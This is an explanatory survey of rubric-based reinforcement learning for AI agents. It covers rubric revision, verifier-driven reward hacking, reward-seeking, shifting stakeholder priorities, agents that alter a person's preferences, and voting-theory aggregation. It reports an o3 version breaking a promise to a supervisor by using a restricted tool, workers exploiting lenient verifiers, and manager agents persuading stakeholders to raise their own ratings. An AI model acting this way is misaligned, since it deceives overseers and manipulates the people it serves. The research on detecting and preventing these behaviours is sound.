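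Across five medical, writing and science benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 52.9 with fixed rubrics, 53.2 when a separate, untrained model revised them, and 56.3 with EvoRubric. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning to write better criteria rather than from revision alone. The results are more convincing because a judge from a different model family scored them. But rubrics from the same model can agree because they share a mistake, much as judges do.

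**RARE** makes the most cautious revisions. It replaces a criterion only when all current answers earn full marks on it. Such a criterion does not affect the advantages, so replacing it loses no information for the current update. The judge then scores the same answers on the new criterion.

Tian and colleagues tested RARE on video scripts, with four training runs per condition. Fixed rubrics gave an average score of 71.98. Replacement criteria that described desirable qualities added 1.98 points, while criteria that penalised flaws in the current scripts added 3.82. Two earlier methods for revising rubrics, adapted to this task, did worse than fixed rubrics. GPT-5.4 wrote the criteria and scored the finished scripts, but human readers who did not know which method produced each script also favoured RARE.

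Once RARE replaces a criterion, the rubric no longer rewards the worker for meeting it. The scripts mostly still met the earlier requirements, but a document may need its signature block every time, so a manager using this method should exempt mandatory criteria from replacement.

### An improved worker or a changed stakeholder

All of these methods revise the rubric because the worker has changed, while the stakeholder's true utility stays the same. Suppose that after some training, every contract the worker writes caps liability. RARE could replace the criterion that checks for a cap with one about ambiguous wording in the cap, but the owner would still want the cap.

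If the owner decides that the cap is no longer worth the higher price, her true utility has changed. The worker then has to unlearn a habit that earlier training rewarded. Comparing its new drafts cannot reveal her decision, because they all still contain the cap. One test is to have her rank some old drafts again. If her ranking has changed and she has learned nothing new about the drafts, her preferences have probably changed.

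Safeguards against one problem can make the other worse. EvoRubric's permanent original rubric keeps the worker from drifting away from the owner's wishes, but it would also keep rewarding a wish she has abandoned. Shan and Shao warn that without such an anchor, updating a rubric and a model together risks feedback loops and drifting criteria.

A manager could avoid this conflict by keeping one rubric for the stakeholder's preferences and another for training. It would change the stakeholder's rubric only in response to evidence about the stakeholder, and would use that rubric to choose the final draft. It could change the training rubric at every step, as long as the training criteria still served those in the stakeholder's rubric.

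### How workers exploit rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two causes of reward hacking. The verifier may give credit for a criterion that the answer does not meet, or the rubric may omit something important.

To study verifier mistakes, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. Three frontier models not used in the training served as a reference panel. On answers the model gave before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

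Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier had rejected at the previous check but now credited. They then calculated an *exploitation rate*:

weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Counting only new credits separates the effects of recent training from mistakes that were there at the start. Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion makes the rate a conservative estimate.

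With GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the apparent progress late in training was false credit. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. Under GPT-4o-mini, it still rose when the workers were larger, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The researchers classified 53,447 false credits into three groups, illustrated here with contract examples:

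- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion requires a delivery date and a penalty for missing it. The contract has only the date, but the verifier passes it.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The verifier infers a liability cap that no clause states.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The verifier accepts a clause about insurance as a limit on liability.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the different kinds of false credit occurred in nearly the same proportions. In a third of all false credits, the criterion combined several requirements and the answer met only some of them. Splitting such criteria before training should therefore prevent many false credits.

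A panel of frontier models is expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt and sample some answers. They then measure how probable the model finds those same answers with and without the rubric:

Δ = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

Δ is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it. Over the four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 training steps of them. By contrast, the training reward under GPT-4o-mini kept rising even though the medical model's performance on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

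A more accurate verifier cannot correct for missing criteria. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

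The uneven weighting of the criteria is a likely explanation. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and the answers' success on them rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Criteria against errors and unwanted content carried 8.6%, and success on them fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became longer and contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, but it fits the medical-advice experiment described earlier, in which rubric coverage rose while appropriateness fell.

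The stronger verifier still reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific faults, a promising remedy given the success of flaw-based criteria in RARE, but they did not test it. They did only one training run per condition, and all their judges were language models, which may share blind spots.

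### Workers that follow the grader

Besides learning particular exploits, a worker can learn *reward-seeking*, a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. This differs from reward hacking because a model can cheat out of habit without representing a grader at all, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. High scores therefore do not show whether a worker is serving the stakeholder or the grader.

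In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes. They train one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one behaviour and the developer prefers the opposite, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If the copies then behave differently on the same task, each doing what it believes the grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking.

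They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but cannot finish the task without it. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

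The trend also appeared in coding style. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions on average sided more with the grader against users and developers, but their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate test, training gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards raised its shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Reinforcement learning may not have this effect on every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result.

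Varied training may make reward-seeking more likely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a formula for how strongly each batch of training reinforces a behaviour:

Δ*θ* = *κη* · *π* · *Ā*

where *κη* is a constant for the training method, *π* is how common the behaviour already is, and *Ā* is its average advantage. In this invented example, a contract-drafting skill appears in 20% of attempts at contracts, while guessing what the grader wants appears in 1% of attempts at any task. Both bring the same advantage. If contracts are one of ten equally common tasks, the skill appears in 2% of all attempts and receives twice as much reinforcement as guessing. If they are one of forty, it appears in 0.5% and receives half as much. The two are equal at twenty tasks. If guessing were half as common at the start, it would take forty tasks.

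*Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a toy model of this process, between how rare reward-seeking is at first and how varied the training has to be for it to dominate. But reading a request carefully also works on every task, so varied training can favour good habits too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test arguments like this one, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

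### One worker for any rubric, or one per stakeholder

In most of these experiments, the model does not see the rubric when it writes its answers, so training will mix the preferences of stakeholders who send similar requests.

In the earlier supplier contract example, suppose that counsel, finance and the product team request contracts equally often, and that the worker cannot tell who is asking. It writes drafts like A, B and C equally often, and each stakeholder's rubric scores one group of all three. The first updates favour A, even though C has the highest average total (0.65, compared with 0.63 for A and 0.55 for B), because the average advantages are +0.07 for A, +0.02 for B and −0.09 for C. Dividing by the standard deviation gives finance's small differences as much influence as the product team's large ones, although nobody chose to combine the stakeholders' preferences this way.

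The company can avoid this by putting the rubric in the prompt during training, so that one worker learns to follow whichever rubric it receives. That worker can serve a new stakeholder immediately, and a revised rubric takes effect with the next request. (Some models take the criterion weights as numbers, as the next section explains.) The worker also trains on all the stakeholders' tasks, which matters because even the general-purpose run of OnlineRubrics used more than 15,000 human-written criteria, far more than most companies could collect from one stakeholder.

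The disadvantage is that the worker cannot learn a preference missing from every rubric, and it can optimise for the exact wording of each criterion. Training on many stakeholders' rubrics may also favour reward-seeking because the training is so varied. When the grader uses the same criteria as a stakeholder's rubric, it is hard to tell whether the worker is following the rubric or the grader.

Training a separate copy of the worker for each stakeholder keeps their preferences separate and lets each copy learn habits that are hard to put into words, if the reward reflects them. The copies can share most of their parameters, as the worker and the rubric writer do in EvoRubrics, so storage need not be a problem. But each copy needs enough training data and its own checks for reward hacking, and it may need retraining if its stakeholder's priorities change.

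There is little direct evidence on which approach works better. Guan and colleagues train a separate model for each field and Tian and colleagues for each type of video, but these models are specialized by kind of work rather than by stakeholder. One worker that follows rubrics seems the better default, because most stakeholders have few tasks and change their minds. A separate copy makes more sense for a stakeholder with stable preferences and thousands of similar tasks. With either approach, the company can keep a few criteria out of both the prompt and the reward, and have a different judge score drafts on them during training. If the reward keeps rising while those scores stall or fall, the company should stop training and inspect the drafts.

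## When a stakeholder's priorities change during a task

Suppose the product team is the only principal for the supplier contract. It weights compliance, low cost and speed at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so the manager keeps draft C. Halfway through the job, the team learns that its launch has slipped by three months and that a regulator will inspect the parts, so it changes the weights to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

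| Draft | Total under the old weights | Total under the new weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0.54 | **0.78** |
| B | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| C | **0.86** | 0.50 |

The drafts are the same as before, but C has gone from first place to last. This time the true utility has changed, not the worker. (Principal weights can also shift as evidence comes in, which a later section covers.)

The manager now has to notice the change, estimate the new weights, tell the workers, and decide which finished work to redo.

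A change in priorities is easy to notice if the team announces it. Otherwise the manager has to rely on indirect signs, such as the team rejecting a draft that scores highly on its rubric or editing clauses it used to leave alone. A single such sign could also mean that the rubric was wrong from the start.

A rough estimate of the new weights can be enough. Suppose the manager knows only that some weight, *x*, has moved from speed to compliance. Draft A then scores 0.54 + 0.4*x* and draft C scores 0.86 − 0.6*x*, so A scores higher once *x* exceeds 0.32. At that point compliance has a weight of 0.42 and speed has 0.38. The manager could therefore nearly always pick the better of the two drafts by asking the stakeholder whether compliance now matters more than speed.

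Rescoring the drafts from the stored verifier scores takes almost no effort, but redoing the work takes much more. The workers may have arranged insurance and shipping around draft C, and the task graph shows which of these tasks depend on the choice of draft. The manager should compare the resources needed to finish each option and ignore those already spent. It should judge any delay by the new weights. If the delay from switching to draft A lowers A's speed score from 0.5 to 0.3, its total falls by 0.02 under the new weights, compared with 0.14 under the old ones.

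### How well agents keep up

Masters and colleagues released the MA-Gym simulator in October 2025. In its standard pattern, the stakeholder emphasises speed at first, quality from about step 35 of 100, and compliance from about step 70. The simulator has 20 workflows, from a marketing campaign to a banking licence application. Seven of them list no compliance preference, so the full pattern cannot apply to them.

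The researchers tested three managers, all using GPT-5, with five runs per workflow.

| Manager | Goal completion | Constraint adherence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Takes a random type of action at each step | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Reasons before each action | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assigns every task at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The manager that did all its planning at the start completed the most goals, even though it could not respond to later changes. Responding may still be useful, because goal completion doesn't penalize a manager for ignoring new weights. It counts finished deliverables, with points fixed in advance. MA-Gym also measures preference alignment as a weighted sum of rubric scores, but the formula doesn't include time, so it is unclear whether work finished before a change is scored under the old weights or the new ones.

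Masters and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4.1. GPT-5 split tasks into smaller ones 14.5 times as often, sent fewer than half as many messages and achieved more of the goals. But the two models' work fitted the stakeholder's preferences about equally well. Both models are now well behind the best available, so we can infer little from these scores about what a current manager could do.

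A more recent test gives better results for some kinds of change. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned ordinary benchmark problems into conversations. They put the original problem at the end so that they could still grade the final answer with the benchmark's answer key. They then invented earlier turns in which the user gave a different detail or asked for a related task. The table shows GPT 5.5's accuracy.

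| Changes during the conversation | Mathematics | Database queries | Web research | Software |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Two revised details | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Two switches of task | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Two of each, plus two late details | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

Revising a detail of the task lowered performance by at most 4 percentage points. The apparent gain on software amounts to two problems out of 50. Switching to a new task lowered performance more in mathematics and database queries. These results are encouraging because new criterion weights resemble a revised detail more than a new task. However, the simulated users stated every change, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can notice an unannounced one.

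Tack and colleagues also tried restating, at each turn, everything the user currently wanted. On database queries with task switches, this raised GPT 5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it achieved without switches. A manager should therefore probably send its workers the whole current rubric, not just a note that, for example, speed matters less now.

Agents do much worse with preferences that nobody has stated. *ACCORD* (2026) tests shopping and travel assistants with simulated users. Some preferences exist from the start, but the user doesn't state them until the agent asks. Others are *unachievable*, such as a colour that is out of stock, and the agent has to report the problem and agree on an alternative with the user. A *triggered* preference forms only when the agent mentions something new. For example, a runner may not know that shoes with carbon-fibre plates exist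 until the agent shows them a pair.

The best model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, satisfied every preference in fewer than 30% of the shopping tasks and about 20% of the travel tasks. In shopping, it scored 0.80 on unstated requirements, 0.82 on unachievable preferences and 0.23 on triggered ones, though the triggered score covers only about 35 preferences in the 100 tasks. In travel planning, the scores were 0.88, 0.61 and 0.65. Instructing the model to consider before every step whether to raise an uncertainty with the user made almost no difference. Newer models may do better, but questions about existing wishes cannot reveal a triggered preference that the user has not formed yet, so the agent has to show the user what is available.

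### Models that take weights as input

A worker that reads "compliance: 0.7" in its prompt has to infer how that number should affect its writing. Some developers instead train a model to respond to the numbers directly, using methods from *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, which keeps a separate reward for each objective, such as compliance or speed. Masters and colleagues describe two traditional versions, one that combines the rewards into a weighted sum and one that learns a set of policies representing different trade-offs. They note that both assume fixed objectives and fail when the weights change during the work.

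A *weight-conditioned* model removes part of this limitation. During training, each request comes with a different set of weights, and the reward for the response is the weighted sum under those weights. The model learns how its output should vary with the weights, so when the stakeholder's priorities change, the manager enters new ones without retraining.

Directional preference alignment, a method from 2024, treats the preference weights as a direction in a space with one axis per objective. It trains the model to write responses that score high along that direction. PARM, from 2025, trains a separate reward model instead of changing the worker's parameters. The reward model takes the preference weights as input and adjusts the probability of each next token as the worker writes. This adjustment requires access to the worker's token probabilities, which developers of closed models usually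 restrict.

In both methods, the objectives stay fixed after training. The product team could move weight from speed to compliance, but it could not add "the supplier must hold spare stock" unless the model had trained on something similar. The team could add that criterion to a written rubric immediately. A system can also combine the two approaches, using numeric weights for a few permanent objectives and a written rubric for everything else.

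Weighted sums also react abruptly to gradual changes. Suppose compliance and speed are the only two criteria. One draft scores 0.9 on compliance and 0.2 on speed, another scores 0.2 and 0.9, and a balanced draft scores 0.5 on both. One of the extreme drafts always has a weighted score of at least 0.55, so the balanced draft is never chosen. When the weight on compliance rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the choice jumps from one extreme to the other. If a team's priorities hover around equal weights, its manager could switch back and forth. At a weight of 0.55, however, switching raises the score by only 0.07, so a manager that considers the effort of redoing the work would usually stay with the current draft.

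### How fast to discount old evidence

If nobody announces a change, the manager has to estimate the current weights from past answers, choices and edits, some of which may be out of date. Personal assistants have the same problem because their memories of a user can also go out of date. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) lists drift in users' tasks, preferences and expertise as one of five kinds of change these agents face, and examines whether stale memories alter the agents' behavior.

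A common solution is to weight each piece of evidence by γᵏ, where *k* is its age in steps and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Evidence loses half its influence in about 14 steps when γ = 0.95, and in one step when γ = 0.5.

In this invented example, the manager gets one rough reading at each step of how much weight the team gives to speed. The readings have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the true weight has dropped from 0.7 to 0.1. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of the discounted average, assuming a long history before the change.

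| Discount factor γ | No change | 5 readings after the change | 20 readings after the change |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | **0.03** | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.21 | **0.07** |
| 0.50 | 0.12 | **0.12** | 0.12 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

A slow discount is best when nothing has changed, but five readings after the change, the estimate is still near the old value. A very fast discount removes the influence of the old weight almost at once, but its estimate stays noisy because it uses so few readings. No single discount factor is best in all three columns.

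Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to the training of language models. They start from *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Ordinary DPO counts all pairs equally, so if preferences have changed, the old pairs pull the model in the wrong direction. Their method, NS-DPO, multiplies the loss for each pair by

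γ^(*T* − *t* − 1)

where *t* is the time step of the comparison and *T* is the present. A pair from the latest step counts fully.

Their theory divides the error into a *learning* part, from having limited and noisy data, and a *tracking* part, from changes in preferences. To balance the two, they set

γ = 1 − √(*B* / (*dT*))

where *B* is an upper limit on how far the preferences have moved in total and *d* is the number of parameters that describe them. For eight parameters and 100 time steps, a limit of 2 gives γ = 0.95, and a limit of 8 gives 0.90. In the setting that Son and colleagues analyse, halving the guaranteed shortfall takes about 16 times as much data, compared with about four times for standard methods that assume fixed preferences. The formula also requires a value for *B*, which a manager would have to guess.

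In the experiments, the researchers trained Llama 2 on pairs labelled by one reward model up to a change-point and by another afterwards, then measured how often it ranked new pairs as the second reward model would. When the change was recent and affected most pairs, NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by as much as 20 percentage points. When nothing had changed, the two did equally well. Telling the model the date of each comparison, without discounting, helped little.

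Switching between reward models is a crude imitation of a person changing their mind. In some of the experiments, the researchers also used the known change-point to set γ. For a change at step 80 of 100, their formula gives γ = 0.77. Smaller tests on artificial data were more reassuring, because final accuracy was similar for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9.

Discounting older evidence makes most sense when preferences drift gradually and without announcement. If the product team announces that speed no longer matters, the manager should immediately set aside the old evidence about speed. But it should not discount the team's requirement for a signature block just because the team stated it a year ago.

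### A new rubric for every turn

In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Huang, Han and colleagues had a model write a new rubric at every turn of a conversation, rather than relying on a single consultation. They studied emotional support, where a person may want comfort at first, then help to understand the problem, and finally help to act. Each rubric has the same three dimensions: affective (recognising feelings), cognitive (understanding the situation) and proactive (helping the person move forward), but the weights and detailed criteria change with the conversation.

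For example, suppose a reply scores 0.4 on the affective dimension, 0.5 on the cognitive dimension and 0.9 on the proactive dimension. If the weights early in the conversation are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its total is 0.48. With later weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the same reply's total is 0.73. The total rises only because the weights changed, so totals from different turns are not comparable. Training avoids this by comparing only replies to the same turn, all scored with the same rubric.

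The rubric writer, based on Qwen3-8B, learns in two stages. It first imitates about 1,500 rubrics that another language model wrote from annotated support conversations. It then trains on 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared, earning a higher reward when its rubric favours the reply they preferred. A further reward depends on the order of the weights. If the preferred reply mostly offers comfort, for instance, the affective dimension should have the largest weight. The trained writer stays fixed while it supplies rewards for training the model that talks to people.

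Huang and colleagues used these rewards in two existing training systems and improved both. On EMPA, a test of empathy, their best model scored 83.54 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, compared with 28.11 for the strongest earlier method. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the scores were 38.44 and 25.42, a much smaller improvement. Because the comparison replaces each system's whole reward, the gain may come partly from better criteria and not only from changing them each turn.

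This method infers what a person needs from patterns in other people's conversations. That may be appropriate for someone in distress, who should not have to fill in a table of weights. A company's product team can answer a question about its priorities, and would probably object if its manager agent changed the weights in a contract without telling it because its last message sounded anxious.

### Which changes to follow

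Following every apparent change would make the manager erratic, and the right response depends on why the stakeholder's answers have changed.

| Reason | Contract example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A new wish | The launch slips, so speed matters less | Use the new weights from now on |
| A corrected mistake | The manager took "soon" to mean this week, but the team meant this quarter | Correct the rubric and check everything based on it |
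| A passing mood | After an angry call with the supplier, the team wants the harshest possible penalties | Delay anything hard to reverse and ask again |
| The agent's influence | The manager's summary listed only draft C's risks, and the team turned against C | Supply the missing information and ask again |

A change in the stakeholder's wishes and a corrected mistake can lead to the same new weights, but they imply different things about the old ones. If the launch has slipped, the old evidence was right at the time and may become relevant again if the launch is brought forward. If the manager misunderstood "soon", the old weight was never right, and it should remove that weight from its records instead of letting it fade.

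Whether to act on a change that may only be a mood depends on how likely it is to last. If *p* is the probability that the product team's compliance-first weights are permanent, draft A has an expected total of 0.78*p* + 0.54(1 − *p*), and draft C has 0.50*p* + 0.86(1 − *p*). A is the better choice if *p* is above about 0.53. If the contract can wait until tomorrow, asking again is usually better than choosing either draft now.

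People sometimes foresee that they will change their minds. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. A product team might likewise ask its manager never to skip the legal review, however rushed the team becomes, and later ask to skip it. The manager could follow the later instruction out of respect for the team's current judgment, or the earlier one because the team made it for exactly this situation. More accurate estimates of the weights would not settle which instruction to follow. The manager can reduce the problem by asking, when the team first sets such a rule, who may cancel it and how.

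### When the agent causes the change

An agent that can influence its stakeholder can also raise its score by changing the stakeholder's priorities. Suppose the workers have finished draft C when the product team learns of the inspection, and the manager's reward is the team's rating at the end of the job. Leaving C in place would earn 0.50. Switching to A would earn 0.78, minus a penalty for the extra work. But if the manager persuades the team that the inspection is a formality, the team returns to its old weights and C earns 0.86. If reassuring messages happen to precede high ratings during training, reinforcement learning will make such messages more common, even if the manager never plans to persuade the team.

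Carroll and colleagues analyse this problem with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities for moving between states, and one fixed reward function. Their version adds *θ*, the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each *θ* has its own reward function *R*(*θ*), and the agent's actions can change *θ* as well as the outside world. If no policy is best under every *θ* the person could come to have, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and somebody has to decide which reward function to use.

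In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob, as he is now, would rate being shown one at −100. But seeing it would turn him into a believer, and from then on he would rate each one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him theories totals 0 after two steps and +100 after three, so over three or more steps it does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in a simple class of these problems, an agent that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to change a person if the person's average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it.

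Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an agent facing changeable preferences.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Encourages changes that make the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, which makes persuasion even more attractive |
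| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can lock in wishes that the person has outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the agent | Gives up on helping the person to develop better preferences, and some unwanted influence remains |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the agent may not alter how they develop | Often permits little except inaction |
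| Myopic reward | Current ones, counting only the next step | Makes the agent less capable and still allows quick forms of influence |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Inaction may be the only acceptable option |

A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time comes close to optimising real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate finished responses, comes close to optimising final reward. A manager that consults the stakeholder once and follows that rubric to the end optimises initial reward. A manager that gets a new rubric at every turn optimises real-time reward if it is trained to maximise the sum of the scores.

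Under the initial reward, changing the person's mind does not change how the agent is judged, so this option looks safest. But the agent would keep the contract on draft C even after the product team had come to care about compliance. Serving an initial wish can also harm the person who had it. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his initial wish encourages him to become a poet and to remain one, however unhappy he is.

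Planning over a shorter period is also only a partial solution. It prevents influence that takes many steps, and it leaves less time for the gains from persuasion to outweigh an initial loss. But it also makes the system ignore later harm. Clickbait attracts attention immediately but erodes trust over time, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), which allows a policy only if it ranks at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it requires a Pareto-efficient one. Suppose the product team could end up with either its speed-first or its compliance-first weights, and that draft B will take effect if the manager does nothing. Draft C fails the test because it scores below B under the compliance-first weights (0.50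 to 0.60). Draft A passes because it beats B under both sets, so the manager should choose A. But if C will take effect by default, A fails because it scores below C under the speed-first weights (0.54 to 0.86), and the manager would leave C in place. The manager's choice therefore depends on which draft is the default, which may be an accident of timing.

These results come from small invented examples, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent's designer knows every reward function and how each action changes it. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues argue that their assumption strengthens the conclusion, because the conflict between earlier and later preferences remains even when nothing is uncertain.

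An agent should not avoid all influence, either. If the product team did not know about the inspection, a good manager would tell it, and the team's weights would change. ACCORD gives an assistant credit for this kind of change when the assistant mentions a feature that the user then decides to want. A salesperson steering a customer towards an expensive extra looks similar. Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematical structure can describe welcome or unwelcome influence, depending on the situation it is taken to represent.

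*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) concludes that an assistant should not aim to match its user's preferences, partly because it is unclear what matching them means once they change. It proposes that the assistant instead follow a standard of good conduct for its role, agreed on by the people the assistant affects. For a manager agent, such a standard might require it to report legal risks promptly, present the drafts fairly and accept the team's decision. This gives clearer guidance about persuasion than any of the eight formulas, although the affected people could disagree about the standard just as they disagree about a contract.

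A company can also protect itself more simply by recording what the manager tells the stakeholder before each change of weights. If a change follows the manager's recommendation, the company can exclude that change from the manager's reward until the stakeholder has heard from someone else, such as counsel, and confirmed it.

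## Combining the rubrics of several stakeholders

Counsel, finance and the product team are all principals with different favourites, and the manager has to choose one supplier contract for all three. The table shows the results of applying three common aggregation rules to their totals, with the winning figure for each rule in bold.

| Draft | Counsel | Finance | Product team | Sum | Lowest total | Totals multiplied |
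|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 1.90 | **0.54** | 0.244 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.66 | 0.36 | 0.151 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.86 | **1.96** | 0.50 | **0.258** |

The *utilitarian* rule adds the totals and picks C. The *egalitarian* rule compares only the lowest totals, to protect whoever does worst, and picks A.

Multiplying the totals gives *Nash welfare*, which usually favours even outcomes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but the product is higher for the even response (2 × 2 = 4, against 3 × 1 = 3). In the contract example, C still has the highest Nash welfare. Switching from A to C multiplies counsel's total by 0.64 and the product team's by 1.59, while finance's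 hardly changes.

Majority voting produces no winner among the three drafts. Counsel and the product team prefer A to B, counsel and finance prefer B to C, and finance and the product team prefer C to A. In this *Condorcet cycle*, each stakeholder has a consistent ranking, but whichever draft the manager keeps, two of the three stakeholders prefer the same other draft.

### Harsanyi's case for a weighted sum

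In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities. His theorem is about choices between lotteries, such as "draft B for certain" or "a coin toss between A and C". It has three conditions:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The agent that chooses for the group also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using a utility function of its own.
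- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent.

The agent's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

*W* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*U*ᵢ + *b*

where the *a*ᵢ are the principal weights and *b* is a constant. If the agent must also side with anyone who has a preference when nobody else objects, the principal weights can all be positive.

In outline, the proof starts from the third condition, which implies that two lotteries are equally good for the agent if they give every person the same expected utility. The agent's expected utility therefore depends only on people's expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries mixes all of these expected utilities in the same proportions, so the agent's must be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities plus a constant.

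The theorem does not determine how much weight each principal gets. Equal weights are a further choice, and the sum would favour A over C if counsel had more than about 1.21 times the weight of each of the others. The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events, and the next section deals with principals who don't.

The egalitarian rule can break the second condition. A lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of C gives counsel and finance an average score of 0.593 each and the product team 0.753. An agent that maximises the lowest average would prefer this lottery to either draft, since the lowest score is 0.54 under A and 0.50 under C. An agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a lottery to both of its outcomes. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that such a preference can be reasonable. If two people have an equal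 claim to something that only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright. Anyone who agrees with Diamond has a reason to reject Harsanyi's second condition, and therefore this argument for the sum.

A rubric system meets some of the conditions easily. A manager can maximise the expected sum of the totals, and with positive principal weights it will never overrule a unanimous preference, as far as the rubrics capture it. The condition on individuals is harder because a rubric only has to rank drafts correctly, and a correct ranking does not show someone's attitude to risk. For counsel, a coin toss between A and C is worth 0.64 on average, compared with 0.60 for B. If the totals were true utilities in Harsanyi's sense, counsel would choose the coin toss over a guaranteed B, but a cautious lawyer might well refuse it. The manager could ask about such gambles,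 but none of the elicitation methods described earlier includes questions about them.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 starts from rankings instead of utilities. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list what Arrow required of a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
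- **A complete and transitive result.** The group can compare any two options, and its ranking contains no cycles.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A against B.

With three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions, which means that one person's preferences become the group's whatever anyone else wants.

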